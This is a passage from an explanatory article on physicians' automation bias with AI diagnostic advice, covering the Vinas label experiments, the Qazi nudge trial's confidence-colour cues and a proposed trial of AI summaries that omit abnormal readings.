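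The labels did not predict recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Correct rating |
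|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | – |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% | – |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients labelled highly sensitive and rated it more effective for them. In the second experiment, they also believed a useless drug worked.

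Following the label at first was reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the patients. But following it produced misleading evidence. In the first experiment, patients labelled highly sensitive got the drug more often, so more of them recovered. At the average treatment rates, the expected number of recoveries was 19.4 among those 30 patients and 14.4 among the other 30. A physician who compared only these totals would conclude that the labels were right. To find the error, she had to compare the treated patients in each group, who recovered 70% of the time whatever their label.

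That explanation does not cover the second experiment, in which the drug made no difference to the totals. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people who often give a treatment and often see a recovery come to believe that the treatment causes the recovery. With the useless drug, the average physician would have seen about 16 recoveries after treatment among the "highly sensitive" patients and 8 among the others.

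Two results also bear on the dispute over automation bias, and both fit the view that people have trouble discarding wrong information from any source. In an earlier study by the same group, members of the public saw similar labels without being told that they came from AI, and the same pattern appeared. In the first experiment with physicians, those who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more closely. Neither result is decisive, because the physicians never saw the labels without the AI description, and a questionnaire may miss attitudes that people do not recognize in themselves.

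Participants reported their own profession on a survey platform, and the task did not include the medical histories that would help a real doctor question a label. Vinas and colleagues therefore advise caution in applying the results to everyday practice. They also think physicians would have taken the contrary evidence more seriously if the system had been described as experimental.

Physicians can also fail to notice when a system gets worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants worked with an AI whose reliability declined during the experiment. Only six reported the decline afterwards, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. Participants' average trust fell slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03, so some may have sensed a problem they could not identify. Half the participants made their own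 judgement before seeing the AI's, but this did not clearly help them notice the decline. When asked directly, a third of them reported it, compared with 42% of the others.

### Warnings and confidence colours

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted in June, reports a second trial, which tested whether software cues could help physicians recognize when to doubt an AI. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training reviewed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. For both groups, the advice was wrong in three cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other saw it with two cues.

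One cue was a general reminder of how accurately ChatGPT answers standard medical test questions. The other was a rating and a traffic light for the case at hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the advice, and the average determined the colour. The rules appear in the trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the test questions is 80%:

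| Three confidence ratings (invented) | Average | Colour | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 75%, 60% | 75% | Red | Below the model's test accuracy |
| 95%, 90%, 85% | 90% | Orange | At or above test accuracy, but below 100% |
| 100%, 100%, 97% | 99% | Orange | At or above test accuracy, but below 100% |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green | Complete confidence from all three |

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports in its abstract that the physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues probably helped, but the benefit could be small.

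The abstract does not give a separate result for correct advice. This is a serious gap because very different effects could produce the 7.6-point effect across all six cases. The cues might have raised scores by 15.2 points when the advice was wrong and changed nothing when it was correct. Or they might have raised scores by 20 points on wrong advice and lowered them by 4.8 points on correct advice, because physicians became suspicious of good suggestions.

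The difference would matter in practice, where far less than half of the advice will probably be wrong. If 5% of it were wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by 0.8 points (0.05 × 15.2). The second would lower it by 3.6 points (0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 4.8). A trial registered at the University of California, San Francisco, could separate the two effects for a different cue, a margin of uncertainty. It will show clinicians AI predictions with or without this margin, and each participant will receive accurate predictions in half the cases and misleading ones in the rest.

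The two trials' figures are not comparable, so they do not show that the cues removed about half of the 14-point loss in the first trial. The second trial had no group with error-free advice, and it used different scoring. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that tracks registered trials, the leading diagnosis could earn 18 points in the second trial. By the same calculation as before, that is 60% of the total, up from 9% in the first.

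The trial also cannot show which cue worked. The reminder of the model's accuracy is the same for every case, so it can make a physician more careful but cannot tell her where to look. The colour flags particular cases and gives a second opinion based on three other assessments. Its usefulness depends on whether the assessing models can detect the error. Errors planted by researchers may be easier to detect than those a model makes by itself, especially since GPT-5.1 was both the adviser and one of the three assessors. If all three assessors make the same mistake as the adviser, the physician sees wrong advice marked green, which could be worse than showing no colour.

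### From advice to summaries

Physicians in these trials often accepted wrong diagnoses from the AI, even though they could have used their medical knowledge to reject them. The cases gave the patient's complaint, history, examination and first laboratory results, so a wrong diagnosis would conflict with some of that information.

An omitted reading, unlike the wrong advice in these trials, does not conflict with medical knowledge. A cardiologist's expertise would give her no reason to reject the constructed summary "Average resting heart rate 62, beta-blocker continued", because the fall it omits appears only in the readings. After twenty hours of AI training, she might remember that summaries leave things out, but she still would not know what is missing from this one. Physicians would therefore probably miss such omissions more often than they missed the wrong advice in the trials. A commission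 error that contradicts medical knowledge, such as an impossible dose, is closer to what the trials tested.

Participants in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues learned the outcome after every decision. Clinicians using these summaries may not, so they also learn less from experience. If the cardiologist renews the higher dose and the patient faints three weeks later, the hospital may treat the faint without anyone connecting it to the summary. If nothing happens, she has one more reason to trust the next summary.

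Confidence colours would also need a different basis, because three models given only the summary would have no evidence against it and might rate it highly. They would need the readings and the dates of dose changes to check the summary by fact enumeration. The general cue would have to change too, because accuracy on medical test questions does not indicate how often a tool leaves out abnormal readings. Event recall would be more relevant. A notice that a tool typically reports half of all abnormal readings would give clinicians good reason to open the graph, but equally good reason not to use the tool.

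A trial of summaries could use the same outcome measure and add the missing group. Researchers would randomly assign cardiologists to receive the source data alone, the data with a complete summary, or the data with a summary that omits the slow heart rate, and record how many reconsider the dose. Suppose 60% do so with the data alone, 90% with the complete summary, and 25% with the incomplete one. The 65-point gap between the two summaries would combine a 30-point benefit from the complete summary and a 35-point harm from the incomplete one, both measured against the data alone.
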